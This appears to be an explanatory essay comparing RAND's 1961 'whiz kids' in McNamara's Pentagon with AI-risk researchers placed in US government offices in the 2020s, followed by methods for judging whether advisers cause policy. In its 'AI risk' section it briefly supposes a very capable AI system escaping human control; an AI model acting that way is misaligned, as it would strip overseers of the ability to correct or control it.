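# Think tank analysts in government, from RAND's whiz kids to AI policy

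## The two groups of analysts and the offices they entered

A think tank is a research organisation that studies public policy and advises governments from outside. In the United States, think tank staff often work in government for a few years and then return. In 1961 a group of analysts, several from the RAND Corporation in California, went to work for Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, and the press called them the "whiz kids". They arrived with developed views about nuclear war and how to choose weapons. In the 2020s, researchers with equally developed views about the dangers of artificial intelligence took posts in the White House, federal agencies, congressional offices and the new government institutes that test AI models.

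In both periods, some government policy came to match what these analysts had believed before they took their government jobs. They may sometimes have caused this, but policy could also have gone the same way without them.

### RAND and the Air Force

The US Army Air Forces created Project RAND in 1946, under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company, to retain the civilian scientists who had helped win the Second World War. Its first assignment was to design a satellite within three weeks. In 1948, according to RAND's *Our History*, the project left Douglas and became an independent nonprofit. The Ford Foundation made it an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan, which together gave the new organisation $1 million to operate on, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*.

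The Air Force remained RAND's main customer. A UMass Amherst biographical account of one RAND analyst describes the RAND of 1959 as a think tank "funded primarily by the Air Force". When Time magazine profiled RAND in 1966, RAND had nearly 1,200 staff, and its head, Franklin Collbohm, had put 95 per cent of their effort into military research.

RAND's mathematicians and engineers worked alongside economists and political scientists. In 1950 they began to study how the Soviet leadership thought. In 1952, by RAND's own account, they produced the first Air Force budget that grouped spending by programme. A study of where to base American bombers followed in 1954. Much of this work addressed the risk that an enemy would destroy bombers on the ground before they could retaliate. The analysts therefore judged a weapon by how much of the force would survive a surprise attack and by the cost of each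 surviving weapon. They called their general method systems analysis, which compares whole military programmes by their cost and by how well they meet a stated objective.

The Air Force left RAND's analysts fairly free to reach unwelcome conclusions. In American Heritage's *Why the Military Can’t Get the Figures Right*, an interview from the 1980s, the former RAND economist Alain Enthoven recalled a study of Polaris, the Navy's missile submarine. RAND in effect advised the Air Force that Polaris was a good weapon and that the Air Force should not fight it. In return for this freedom, RAND's people did not talk to the press, the Army or the Navy, and even inside the Air Force few officers outside headquarters saw their work. Enthoven thought that both sides were surprised when analysts who had advised the Air Force in confidence went to work for the Secretary of Defense.

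### Why McNamara wanted them

McNamara took office on 21 January 1961, weeks after becoming president of the Ford Motor Company. According to the OSD Historical Office's official history of the Pentagon, he found that military officers planned in terms of missions and weapons while civilians budgeted in terms of personnel, procurement and construction, so nobody could easily say what a mission cost. He addressed this with the budgeting system known as PPBS. He also thought that each service looked after its own interests, and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the services' senior officers, settled their differences by compromises that suited nobody's strategy.

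Enthoven explained that a new weapon such as Polaris had no one to speak for it at the bargaining table, because the admiral there commanded aircraft carriers and the general commanded bombers. McNamara needed staff who understood weapons but had no loyalty to any of the armed services. *Civilian Control*, a chapter in the Cambridge University Press book *I Made Mistakes*, quotes his reason for wanting civilian "security intellectuals", which was to "avoid becoming a captive of the Chiefs".

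Five men from RAND matter most to the story.

- Charles Hitch led RAND's economics division from 1948 and then served as the Pentagon's comptroller, its chief budget officer, from 1961 to 1965, according to INFORMS's *Charles J. Hitch*.
- Alain Enthoven worked under Hitch at RAND from 1956 and later ran the Pentagon's systems analysis office.
- Henry Rowen, a RAND economist, was Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for International Security Affairs from 1961 to 1964, and returned to RAND as its president in 1967, as the Hoover Institution records.
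- William Kaufmann joined RAND in 1956 and moved to MIT in 1961; MIT News' *William W. Kaufmann, professor emeritus of political science, 90* (2008) adds that he was a Pentagon consultant under every president from Kennedy to Carter.
- Daniel Ellsberg came to RAND in 1959 to study the control of nuclear weapons and, according to *Daniel Ellsberg’s Bio*, drafted official guidance on war plans in 1961. He is better known for leaking the Pentagon Papers ten years later.

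Kaufmann and Ellsberg did their 1961 work as consultants. They had access to the Pentagon but didn't run any part of it, so the distinction between insiders and outside advisers was already unclear.

Accounts of the period often treat "whiz kid" and "former RAND analyst" as the same thing. Even the official history introduces the whiz kids as bright young men who had refined systems analysis at RAND. The usual lists are more mixed. A common one has fourteen names, including Harold Brown, a physicist who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, the journalist Howard Margolis, and Adam Yarmolinsky, a lawyer who was McNamara's special assistant. It also includes J. Edward Lundy, who belonged to an earlier set of "whiz kids", the young managers at Ford who had included McNamara. The list omits Hitch, the most senior of the RAND recruits.

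The press used the name "whiz kid" loosely from the start. In *Joseph A. Califano Jr*, Califano, a lawyer with no background at RAND, recalls joining McNamara in 1961 and being proud to count as a whiz kid. A whiz kid's support for a policy is therefore no evidence that the policy came from RAND. Califano adds that the name was a term of disdain among the senior officers. In 1963 Thomas White, a former Air Force chief of staff, complained of "over-confident, sometimes arrogant young professors, mathematicians, and other theorists", a remark reprinted in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*.

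### The AI researchers and their funder

In AI policy, the think tank closest to RAND's old role is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown University in 2019. The other main one is RAND itself, which now has about 2,000 staff, works on health and housing as well as defence, and has made AI one of its large subjects again. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, went on to oversee policy on technology and national security in the Biden White House and then became RAND's chief executive.

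Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which worked mainly with the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and reports giving more than $4 billion since 2014, across all causes (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The fullest early account of its part in AI policy is Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a critical investigation from October 2023. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before the centre's launch and $42 million more in 2021, which made up almost all of its funding. RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI, and $10 million a month later for biosecurity. CSET and RAND both told Politico that their funders had no say in their conclusions.

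Open Philanthropy also paid for placement fellowships, programmes that train people and help them get fixed-term positions in government offices or think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022, drew the most attention. Its fellows went to the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, to two congressional committees that handle AI, and to the personal offices of several senators. Three of those senators, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, were Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's main partners on AI legislation.

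The AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, gave such researchers another way into government. Britain and the United States both announced theirs in November 2023. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute. The American one began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been CAISSI since autumn 2026. An institute devoted to AI testing suits a specialist better than McNamara's Pentagon did, where many offices dealt with nuclear weapons among other things. Its applicants are also more likely to share a view of why the testing matters.

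### What they mean by "AI risk"

In this network, "AI risk" usually means the chance that future AI systems cause a catastrophe. A model might help someone make a biological weapon, or a very capable system might escape human control. The worst case is human extinction. In May 2023, leading figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a public letter warning of a "risk of extinction from AI". The Center for AI Safety, another recipient of Open Philanthropy's money, organised the letter. Many of the people involved belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out from evidence how to do the most good. Part of the movement concentrates on threats to human survival.

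Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that attention to extinction would distract lawmakers from harms AI systems were already causing, such as producing biased results and spreading misinformation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would legislate on AI only once. RAND's spokesman answered that analysts could study catastrophic and everyday harms at the same time. Analysts can do both, but Venkatasubramanian's concern was about the attention of Congress.

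People in the network also disagreed about the risks of AI. Some CSET researchers stressed present harms, and Open Philanthropy said it funded many people who did not share its worries about catastrophe. Its grants are therefore weak evidence of what the recipients believed.

### How the two eras differ

RAND in the 1950s relied on government money, while the AI researchers relied far more on philanthropy. The difference is easy to exaggerate, because the Ford Foundation helped to set RAND up and in 1952 enlarged its loan so that RAND could work on other subjects. RAND's income was $556 million in 2025, so the two grants of 2023 would come to about 3 per cent of one year's revenue. CSET depended far more heavily on a single donor.

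The funders' interests also differed. The Air Force had a stake in what RAND concluded, and former RAND analysts later opposed the bomber it most wanted, the B-70. Critics of Open Philanthropy pointed to its ties with companies that new laws would regulate. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy replied that nobody involved was acting for profit, and that rules for the most advanced models would burden those companies more than their smaller rivals. Moskovitz said any return on his investment would go to charity.

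The analysts of 1961 entered a single department, where McNamara was their patron. Califano writes that McNamara took the job on the condition that he would control every appointment in the department. He was close to President Kennedy and willing to overrule the Joint Chiefs even when they were unanimous, so an analyst's main task was often to convince him. The AI researchers had no equivalent patron. The senators who took Horizon fellows came from both parties and had no authority over one another or over the agencies.

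The two groups also differed in rank. Hitch was an Assistant Secretary of Defense with his own staff. A congressional fellow is a temporary aide, and Heinrich's office stressed that its fellow always worked under senior staff. Matheny's White House position was closer to Hitch's. Influence is easier to trace in the older case because so many of the decisions went through one office. The newer case has the advantage that some offices took these researchers and others did not, so the offices can be compared.

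### Did the people cause the policy?

Enthoven thought that people made the difference. He said in the LBJ Presidential Library's *Oral History Transcript* (1968) that by 1959 he was frustrated that good RAND studies "seemed to be ending up in the files" with no visible result. He took a job in the Pentagon in May 1960, before Kennedy's election, to see the problem at first hand. His account of why he moved is believable, but it is weaker evidence of what the move achieved, since by the time of the interview he headed the office whose worth was in question. Time's profile suggests that a study could change policy on its own. It credits a RAND study with persuading the Pentagon to give up vulnerable overseas bomber bases, saving $1 billion a year, and does not mention any analyst taking office to bring that about. However, it does not describe how the Pentagon reached the decision, so the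 credit could be misplaced.

McNamara did not need RAND to tell him to take control of the services. Congress had given the Secretary more authority in a 1958 law, and *Civilian Control* argues that his predecessor, Thomas Gates, had already laid out most of the reform agenda. Hitch recalled that McNamara intended to be the kind of Secretary Eisenhower had wanted in 1958. The analysts' contribution could have been the method and the particular choices that came out of it.

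The same difficulty appears with the 2023 proposal to license advanced AI, which would have required companies to get the government's permission to develop the most powerful models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put licensing into their legislative framework. Blumenthal's office had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who had served in the White House with Matheny, had sent a licensing plan to about 40 congressional staff that spring, and Matheny recommended licensing to a House committee. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it. Blumenthal's spokesman would not say whether the fellow was working on the plan, only that the senator made his own decisions.

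Alstott also testified to a Senate panel that September about the dangers of AI. Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that what he had heard "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", so he may well have been frightened before Alstott spoke.

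## Four explanations for why policy matches a think tank's views

The hearing transcript doesn't show whether Alstott changed Romney's mind or confirmed a fear he already had. The same difficulty comes up whenever a government adopts a policy that a think tank recommended, because the match has four possible explanations.

- Transmission: a person brings an idea into an office, and the office decides differently because of it.
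- Selection: an official hires a person because they already agree.
- Shared circumstances: the official and the think tank reach the same view separately, from the same events or information.
- Justification: an official decides for other reasons and afterwards explains the decision in the analysts' terms.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same policy, but a historian would expect to find different evidence in the records for each.

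| | Timing | Drafts | Dissent | The official's earlier statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission | The official's view changes after the analyst arrives | The idea appears once the analyst has worked on the text | Colleagues argue against the analyst and lose | Neutral or opposed |
| Selection | The official held the view before hiring the analyst | The first draft already contains the policy | Little inside the office, more outside it | Already in favour |
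| Shared circumstances | Many people change their views after the same event, including people who never met the analyst | Offices without an analyst write similar policies in different words | People divide by what they know, not by whom they work with | Change at the time of the event |
| Justification | The decision comes before the analysts' argument | The conclusion stays fixed while the reasons change | The analysts object to details and nobody acts on it | Give different reasons for the same policy |

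Timing is the easiest of these to misread. McNamara hired analysts from RAND and then changed how the Pentagon budgeted. That order fits transmission, but it would have been the same if he had wanted the change all along. To distinguish the two, a researcher needs to know when the official came to hold the view, which may be years before the policy.

Drafts have a similar weakness. A draft looks much the same whether an aide persuaded a senator to add a clause or typed up one the senator asked for. It is more useful when the instructions that led to it also survive.

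An official's earlier statements are often too general to show which explanation is right. A senator may have said for years that the government should regulate AI without ever considering how powerful a model must be before the rules apply. It is therefore better to explain each part of a policy separately. Selection might explain why the senator wanted a law, and transmission might explain the threshold in it.

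Justification is hard to detect because the official has a reason to hide it. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) accepted in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on experts in international politics, that leaders sometimes seek advice to justify what they already want to do. If the policy fails, they can share the blame with the experts. Haas added that experts brought in for these reasons may still move policy towards goals the leaders did not start with.

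### People or documents

Even when an idea came from a think tank, the person who took the government job may not have mattered, because officials can read a report without hiring its author. Enthoven's frustration at RAND suggests that reports need someone inside government to influence policy, but Time's account of the bomber-base study suggests that a report can do so without one.

A small table makes the disagreement precise. Let Y(person, document) be 1 if the government adopts the policy and 0 if it does not, where person and document are each 1 if present and 0 if absent.

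| | No report | The report exists |
|---|---|---|
| The next most likely candidate holds the post | Y(0,0) | Y(0,1) |
| The analyst holds the post | Y(1,0) | Y(1,1) |

Given that the report exists, the person's effect is Y(1,1) − Y(0,1). "Person absent" has to mean that the next most likely candidate held the post, because the office would have filled the job. The replacement test is therefore whether policy would have differed under that candidate.

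The effect of the report with its authors outside government is Y(0,1) − Y(0,0). The document-only test asks whether the report would have had the same effect from there. The two differences add up to the whole change:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] + [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)]

If the report alone would have led to the same policy, then the outcome without the appointment, Y(0,1), equals the outcome with it, Y(1,1), and the appointment changed nothing. If Enthoven was right that RAND's studies went unread, then Y(0,1) was about the same as Y(0,0), the outcome with neither report nor appointment, and the studies needed someone in government to affect policy.

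Sometimes there is no correct way to divide the credit between the report and the analyst. Suppose the government adopts a policy only when it has both, so that Y(1,1) is 1 and the other three outcomes are 0. Removing either one loses the policy, so the think tank and the analyst can each correctly claim that it depended on their contribution. Each contribution has an effect of 1, although only one policy changed.

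The person and the document may also depend on each other. A former think tank analyst in government may commission a report that old colleagues would not otherwise have written. Without the analyst there would be no report, so the relevant comparison is between the outcome with both, Y(1,1), and the outcome with neither, Y(0,0).

Only one of the four outcomes happens in any real case, so a researcher has to estimate the other three by comparing cases or reasoning about what people would have done.

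### A worked example

In an invented example, a fellowship places analysts in government offices, and these analysts back a certain kind of policy 80 per cent of the time. The average candidate for such jobs backs it 40 per cent of the time. An observer could easily take the 40-percentage-point gap as a measure of the fellowship's influence.

But the office would otherwise have hired the runner-up, not the average candidate. The runner-up made the same shortlist and backs the policy 70 per cent of the time, so the placement raises the chance that staff back it by 10 points. Staff also have little influence on the official, who adopts the policy 60 per cent of the time when they back it and 50 per cent when they don't.

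- With the placed analyst, the chance of adoption is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58.
- With the runner-up, it is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57.

The placement changes policy by 0.10 × 0.10, or one percentage point.

The result depends heavily on the official. If the official adopted the policy 90 per cent of the time with staff backing and 10 per cent without, the same placement would add 8 percentage points. If the runner-up were also no keener on the policy than the average candidate, it would add 32. Placing someone matters most where few like-minded people are in line for the job and the official relies on staff. A large effect is unlikely in an office that attracts mainly like-minded applicants, even if its staff agree closely with the think tank.

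Comparing offices can make the illusion worse. Suppose sympathetic officials hire the placed analysts, and adopt the policy 80 per cent of the time when their analyst backs it and 70 per cent when the analyst doesn't. Less sympathetic officials hire average candidates, and adopt the policy 40 per cent of the time with their analyst's backing and 30 per cent without it. Overall, the sympathetic offices then adopt the policy 78 per cent of the time and the others 34 per cent. The placements still account for only one point of that 44-point gap.

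A placed analyst may also be better at the job than the runner-up, which the reasoning so far ignores. In the original example, suppose the official adopts the policy 70 per cent of the time when the placed analyst argues for it, because that analyst argues well, and 60 per cent of the time, as before, when the runner-up does. Placing the analyst then raises the chance of adoption from 57 to 66 per cent. Most of that gain comes from skill, which would not show up in a count of who supports what.

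### Why network data cannot separate influence from agreement

Statistics cannot in general solve this problem, even for a researcher with records of hundreds of officials, their staff and their positions. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) proved that observational data generally cannot separate homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate with each other, from contagion, the paper's term for influence.

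Their example is the question parents ask, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian might follow Joey off the bridge because Joey inspired him, which is transmission. Selection could explain it in two ways. They might have become friends because both like jumping off bridges, or because both like roller coasters, and an underlying taste for thrills explains both the friendship and the jumping. The last explanation is shared circumstances. Both might have been on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapsed in November 1940, when jumping was safer than staying.

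The proof rests on a few assumptions, which fit government offices well. Each person has some lasting trait that is missing from the data, such as a long-held worry about technology. The trait affects both whom the person works with and what positions they take. One person's earlier position can influence another's later one only if the two are connected.

If an analyst called for AI licensing last year and works for a senator this year, the analyst's past position predicts the senator's future vote even if the two never discuss licensing. The position is evidence of the analyst's trait. Because the two chose to work together, the analyst's trait is evidence of the senator's, which helps predict how the senator will vote.

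The same data can therefore arise with or without influence, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help tell which occurred. Nor does controlling for both people's past positions, or assuming that all the variables are linearly related. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study that matched users of an instant messaging service on 46 characteristics to find out whether friends persuaded each other to adopt a new product. Some trait outside the 46 could still have affected both friendship and adoption.

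Other researchers had tried to solve this problem by looking at who names whom as a friend. If Ian names Joey but Joey does not name Ian, Joey should influence Ian more than Ian influences Joey. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people with no influence in them. In about 77 per cent of the simulations, people who were named still seemed to influence those who named them more than the reverse, as they would with real influence. This can happen when the people whom others name differ systematically from the people who name them. Analysts and officials in Washington certainly differ systematically, so the direction of a tie between them is not reliable evidence of influence.

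Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, crediting a trait with causing choices that people copied from one another. In another simulation, people mostly associated with their own type and copied their neighbours' choices, which were random at the start. After a while each type had its own typical choice, although being of that type did not cause it. Within a single run, the association even reversed. If effective altruists in Congress turned out to favour licensing more than other staff do, the reason might be their philosophy, or they might have picked up the view from one another.

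*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds a second obstacle, "environmental confounding", in which people with ties to each other are also exposed to the same outside events. For example, an analyst and an official in one agency read the same intelligence reports. Even a perfect measure of their personal traits would not rule out those reports as the reason their views match.

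There are some ways to solve this problem, but each needs extra information or an extra assumption. The obvious one is to measure the hidden trait. Measuring either the part that affects people's ties or the part that affects their positions is enough. For example, a researcher who knew exactly why an official hired each staff member could compare people hired for the same reasons. Shalizi and Thomas, however, call measuring everything relevant "Utopian".

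A neater method adds a third person who resembles the first but could not have had any influence. Felix Elwert and Nicholas Christakis used ex-wives as this comparison when they studied how a wife's death affects her husband's risk of dying. The government equivalent might be an analyst whom an official chose but who never started work, perhaps for lack of a security clearance. If the official's later decisions match the views of analysts who started work more closely than those of analysts who didn't, influence is a reasonable explanation for the difference.

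Shalizi and Thomas also suggest repeatedly dividing a network into random halves and checking whether the past positions of one half predict the later positions of the other. Averaged over all the divisions, they will do so only if influence exists. The test is weak, though, and it fails if a person's hidden trait can affect others by any route besides the recorded positions. Another approach is to calculate the largest correlation that like-mindedness alone could produce, so that anything larger would point to influence, but they left that calculation to future work. Controlling for the clusters in a network may reduce the error but usually will not remove it.

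Officials usually choose their own advisers, so when the two agree, it is hard to tell whether the adviser influenced the official or they already thought alike. Random assignment would remove this confusion, and researchers have looked for situations close to it among judges and legislative staff.

### Process tracing

The proof by Shalizi and Thomas applies to data on who knew whom and who supported what. A historian may have better material, such as a diary entry or a memo with handwritten comments. Process tracing tests rival explanations of one case by checking for the evidence each predicts at every step. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) sets out four standard tests, which differ in how much a researcher learns when an explanation passes or fails.

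A hoop test checks something that must be true if an explanation is right. If an official got an idea from an analyst and acted on it, the official must have encountered the idea before deciding. An order signed a week before the analyst's idea reached the office rules out transmission. But if the idea arrived first, that proves little, because officials hear many ideas.

Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, while failing one weakens it only slightly. A private note in which an official wrote "I was against this until this morning's briefing" would be a smoking gun. Most officials write no such notes, so the lack of one is only weak evidence against the explanation.

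Straw-in-the-wind evidence, such as a friendly lunch between the official and the analyst, makes an explanation slightly more or less likely. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others, but such tests are rare in politics. One might require a series of dated documents showing that an official rejected a proposal, heard the case for it from one person, received no new information from anyone else, and reversed the decision the same day.

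Collier warns against treating these categories rigidly, because the same document can be strong evidence to one researcher and weak evidence to another who knows more about the office. He also insists that researchers describe events carefully before discussing causes. For example, a researcher who wants to show that an official changed position in March must first establish what the official thought in February.

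Bayes' rule expresses the same reasoning in numbers. A researcher starts with some odds that transmission occurred and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if transmission occurred divided by the chance of seeing it if not:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) took Fairfield's earlier study of taxing economic elites in unequal democracies and replaced its named tests with explicit probabilities.

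The figures below are invented, but they show why some kinds of evidence deserve much more weight than others. The last two columns give the researcher's updated probability that transmission occurred, starting from 50 or 20 per cent.

| Evidence | Chance if transmission occurred | Chance if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's text matches the think tank's report | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
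| The text does not match | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 20% | 6% |
| A record shows the official changing their mind after a briefing | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 91% | 71% |
| No such record exists | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 34% | 12% |

Matching text is weak evidence of transmission because it is also common without it. An official who already agrees with a report may copy its wording to save time, and one who wants to justify a decision has good reason to quote experts. Specialists in a field also tend to use the same phrases. The absence of matching text would count against transmission more than its presence counts in favour, as in a mild hoop test.

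A recorded change of mind is strong evidence because it would be unlikely under the other explanations. Someone hired for already agreeing with the official would have no need to change their mind. The no-cities doctrine, under which the United States would at first spare enemy cities in a nuclear war, is a good place to look for such a record because McNamara heard the case for it in person.

It is easy to count the same evidence twice when using these numbers. Ten matching phrases in one paragraph are worth little more than one, because a single act of copying would produce all ten. Treating them as separate evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each, would wrongly give a combined ratio of about 58.

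In a 2019 addendum, Collier notes that rival explanations do not always exclude each other, drawing on the political scientist Sherry Zaks. An official might hire an analyst because they share a goal, then learn from the analyst how to reach it. Testing "selection" against "transmission" would therefore force a false choice. A better test compares "selection alone" with "selection followed by transmission", since only one of those can be true.

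Few historians will put numbers on how strongly a memo supports a claim, and any numbers they chose would be open to argument. In *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of a later book by Fairfield and Charman, Bennett (2022) thinks the logic helps even scholars who use it informally, because it clarifies the reasoning that process tracing already relies on. A researcher who has to estimate how often matching text appears without any influence will be slower to treat it as proof of influence.

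Even a convincing record of a changed mind doesn't settle the replacement test. The runner-up for the job might have given the same briefing, or the report's authors might have given it as visitors. To find out, a researcher would need to know who else was available and what they thought.

### Epistemic communities

One theory in political science is that experts change policy through epistemic communities. Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and a claim to authority on some policy question. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Haas held that, unlike an interest group, they would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs.

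In this theory, experts gain influence when leaders are uncertain, often after a crisis. Leaders who don't understand a problem may not know what their own interests are, so they ask specialists. The specialists explain the problem and narrow the possible responses. Some then take government jobs, where their views can outlast the crisis.

Haas firmly believed that people matter more than documents. He wrote that ideas "would be sterile without carriers". In the notation above, he expected Y(0,1) to be close to Y(0,0).

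Adler (1992) applied the theory to nuclear arms control in *The emergence of cooperation*. He described an American community of strategists and scientists who worked out why two enemies might both gain by limiting their weapons. The US government based its negotiations with the Soviet Union on their ideas, which Soviet leaders came to accept too. This led to the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Members of the community wanted the same short-term measures for different reasons. According to Adler, one group blamed war on clashing national interests, while the other thought that weapons themselves caused tension.

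Adler had good reason to expect experts to matter here, because nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders had to depend on theories. He also reports that most senior officers found the theories "odd", partly because they seemed to imply that the United States should not target Soviet forces. If circumstances alone had made arms control obvious, it should have been obvious to the officers too.

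On the other hand, Adler quotes President Eisenhower's reaction to the idea of nuclear war: "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". A president could dread nuclear war without an epistemic community's influence. The belief that missile defences make nuclear war more likely is much less obvious, and the case for the experts' influence is strongest there.

Critics object that the theory assumes what it has to show. A researcher can start with a treaty, find the experts who wanted it, describe their work and conclude that they caused it. Adler lists ten things the arms control community did, including producing technical knowledge, helping to persuade Congress and carrying ideas to the Soviet Union. All ten could be true even if the government would have signed a similar treaty without the community's work. Adler writes that the government "selected" the community's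 ideas, so showing causation requires explaining why it chose them.

David Toke, another critic, complained that Haas gave experts too much credit for shaping what decision-makers wanted, and interest groups and social movements too little. Dunlop answered in *Epistemic Communities* that Toke had partly misread the philosophy behind the approach, but agreed that its treatment of other groups was a problem. Cross (2013) found in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most of the research still looked narrowly at groups of scientists and relied on single cases. Single cases make the objection hard to answer, because researchers tend to choose ones in which the experts got their way.

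Haas had asked for more than this. He told researchers to identify the outcomes that experts prevented and to consider other explanations. He also wanted them to compare countries where a community was active with countries where it was not, and to compare the periods before and after its involvement. His method would answer much of the criticism if researchers followed it properly.

The weakness matters outside academic political science because people in the AI policy network have taken encouragement from the arms control story. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The emergence of cooperation*, recommends Adler's article and says his scientists and strategists resemble the effective altruism community in many ways. It concludes that expert communities can greatly influence powerful institutions through strategic action. A commenter had already used Adler's work to draw lessons for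 governing military AI.

In *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making*, Löblová (2018) studied experts who wanted European governments to assess whether medical treatments were worth their cost before paying for them, and included a case where the experts failed. In Poland, they trained health officials, gained influence in the ministry and convinced the minister. In the Czech Republic, an epistemic community pursued the same goal but the government did not set up a system for these assessments, so having an active group of experts was evidently not enough.

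Löblová suggests that the answer may depend partly on what officials want from experts, which can be a solution to an urgent problem or support for a position they already hold. The Polish ministry was struggling to comply with a European directive and to define which health services the public system should cover. It urgently needed the experts' solution and also had the experts on the inside, so the Polish success does not show how much either factor would have achieved alone.

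## How analysts are chosen and hired into government

In the best-recorded hires of both periods, a senior official recruited a former colleague from his own think tank. Charles Hitch chose Alain Enthoven, who had worked under him at RAND. Sixty years later, Jason Matheny chose Ben Buchanan, a researcher at CSET, where Matheny had been the founding director. Both officials knew how their recruits thought before making the offer, so each pair probably agreed on much from the start. Whether the hire also changed policy depends partly on who else could have done the job. The law and the source of the money both affected who that could be.

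### Why McNamara chose Hitch

Campaign work was one way into the Pentagon. While running for president, John F. Kennedy appointed Senator Stuart Symington to chair a committee on how to organise the Defense Department. Roswell Gilpatric, a lawyer and former Undersecretary of the Air Force, served on the committee and then became McNamara's deputy. *Civilian Control* reports that McNamara described Gilpatric as his "alter-ego".

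Hitch owed his job to his reputation. Time's 1961 profile *Brains Behind the Muscle* reports that McNamara, while looking for a comptroller, heard high officials praise Hitch and hired him, saying "Your dossier is the fullest." Hitch was 50, a former Rhodes Scholar who had worked with American wartime intelligence in England. McNamara's remark suggests that he had compared several dossiers and would have hired someone else if Hitch had refused. Time does not name the other candidates, so it is hard to say whether they would have run the budget differently.

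Hitch had also just published *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* with a RAND colleague (Hitch and McKean, 1960). They treated defence as a problem of using limited resources well. They considered what resources the nation has, what share should go to security, and how efficiently the defence departments use that share. They also criticised the Pentagon's financial management.

Time's account suggests that Hitch's reputation, more than this book, got him the job. Time called the book a "brain-numbing tome" and gave officials' praise for Hitch as the reason McNamara hired him. McNamara could still have read the book without telling a reporter, and the officials who recommended Hitch could have admired him partly because of it. If McNamara did hire Hitch because he had read the book, it deserves some of the credit for whatever Hitch did next.

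McNamara had studied economics, worked as a statistical control officer in the Second World War, and used the same techniques at Ford, so he did not need a book to interest him in managing by numbers. According to *The Other Legacy of Robert McNamara* (Rej, 2016), he thought Kennedy had appointed him for that experience. Any comptroller he chose would probably have shared this interest.

McNamara's taste does not explain why he got RAND's methods in particular, since a finance manager from Ford might also have satisfied it. Rej quotes a 1958 paper in which Hitch argued that economists could treat military problems as "maximization subject to constraints", or getting the best result within fixed limits. Hitch added that military and other officials had no such framework. McNamara may have been looking for a good manager and also got a theory of defence.

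Not everyone at RAND favoured tighter central control. Hounshell (1997), a history of RAND's Cold War research, describes a project in RAND's economics department, led by Burton Klein, on how the military developed new weapons. Klein's group concluded that a strictly hierarchical, centralised organisation could not manage research efficiently. In 1958 Klein argued in Fortune magazine that there were already too many decision-makers and too many obstacles to new ideas. He wrote that the truth was "precisely the reverse" of the common view, which favoured better planning, stricter control from the top and an end to duplication between the services.

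Klein's argument concerned research and development, while McNamara's reforms covered the whole budget, so a person could consistently support both. But a Secretary who wanted to centralise the Pentagon would have found Hitch's work more useful than Klein's. Someone who knew only that McNamara was hiring from RAND could not have predicted which of these arguments he would hear.

### How Hitch built his staff

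Enthoven was already at the Pentagon when McNamara picked Hitch. Hitch had suggested the move while both men were at RAND, and Enthoven had joined the research and engineering office on what he expected to be a year's leave. He told the LBJ Presidential Library that Hitch phoned him "almost immediately" after becoming comptroller and offered him a leading part in "the management reforms that he intended to carry out".

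By this account, Hitch already intended to reform the Pentagon when he called Enthoven, so Enthoven can't have given him the idea by working in his office. But the two had discussed the Pentagon's failings at RAND, and Enthoven may have shaped the details later. Because of the call, Enthoven moved from an office that dealt with research to one that dealt with the whole budget. He became deputy comptroller for systems analysis in 1961 and a Deputy Assistant Secretary in 1962. In 1965 the department created an Assistant Secretary's post for systems analysis, and the Senate confirmed him in it.

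Rej writes that Hitch also brought in specialists in microeconomics and in operations research, the use of mathematics to plan military operations. According to Hounshell, the other RAND researchers McNamara hired had all learned from Hitch and McKean's book, which became the "operation manual" for McNamara's changes. When several of these analysts gave McNamara the same advice, their opinions were therefore not fully independent.

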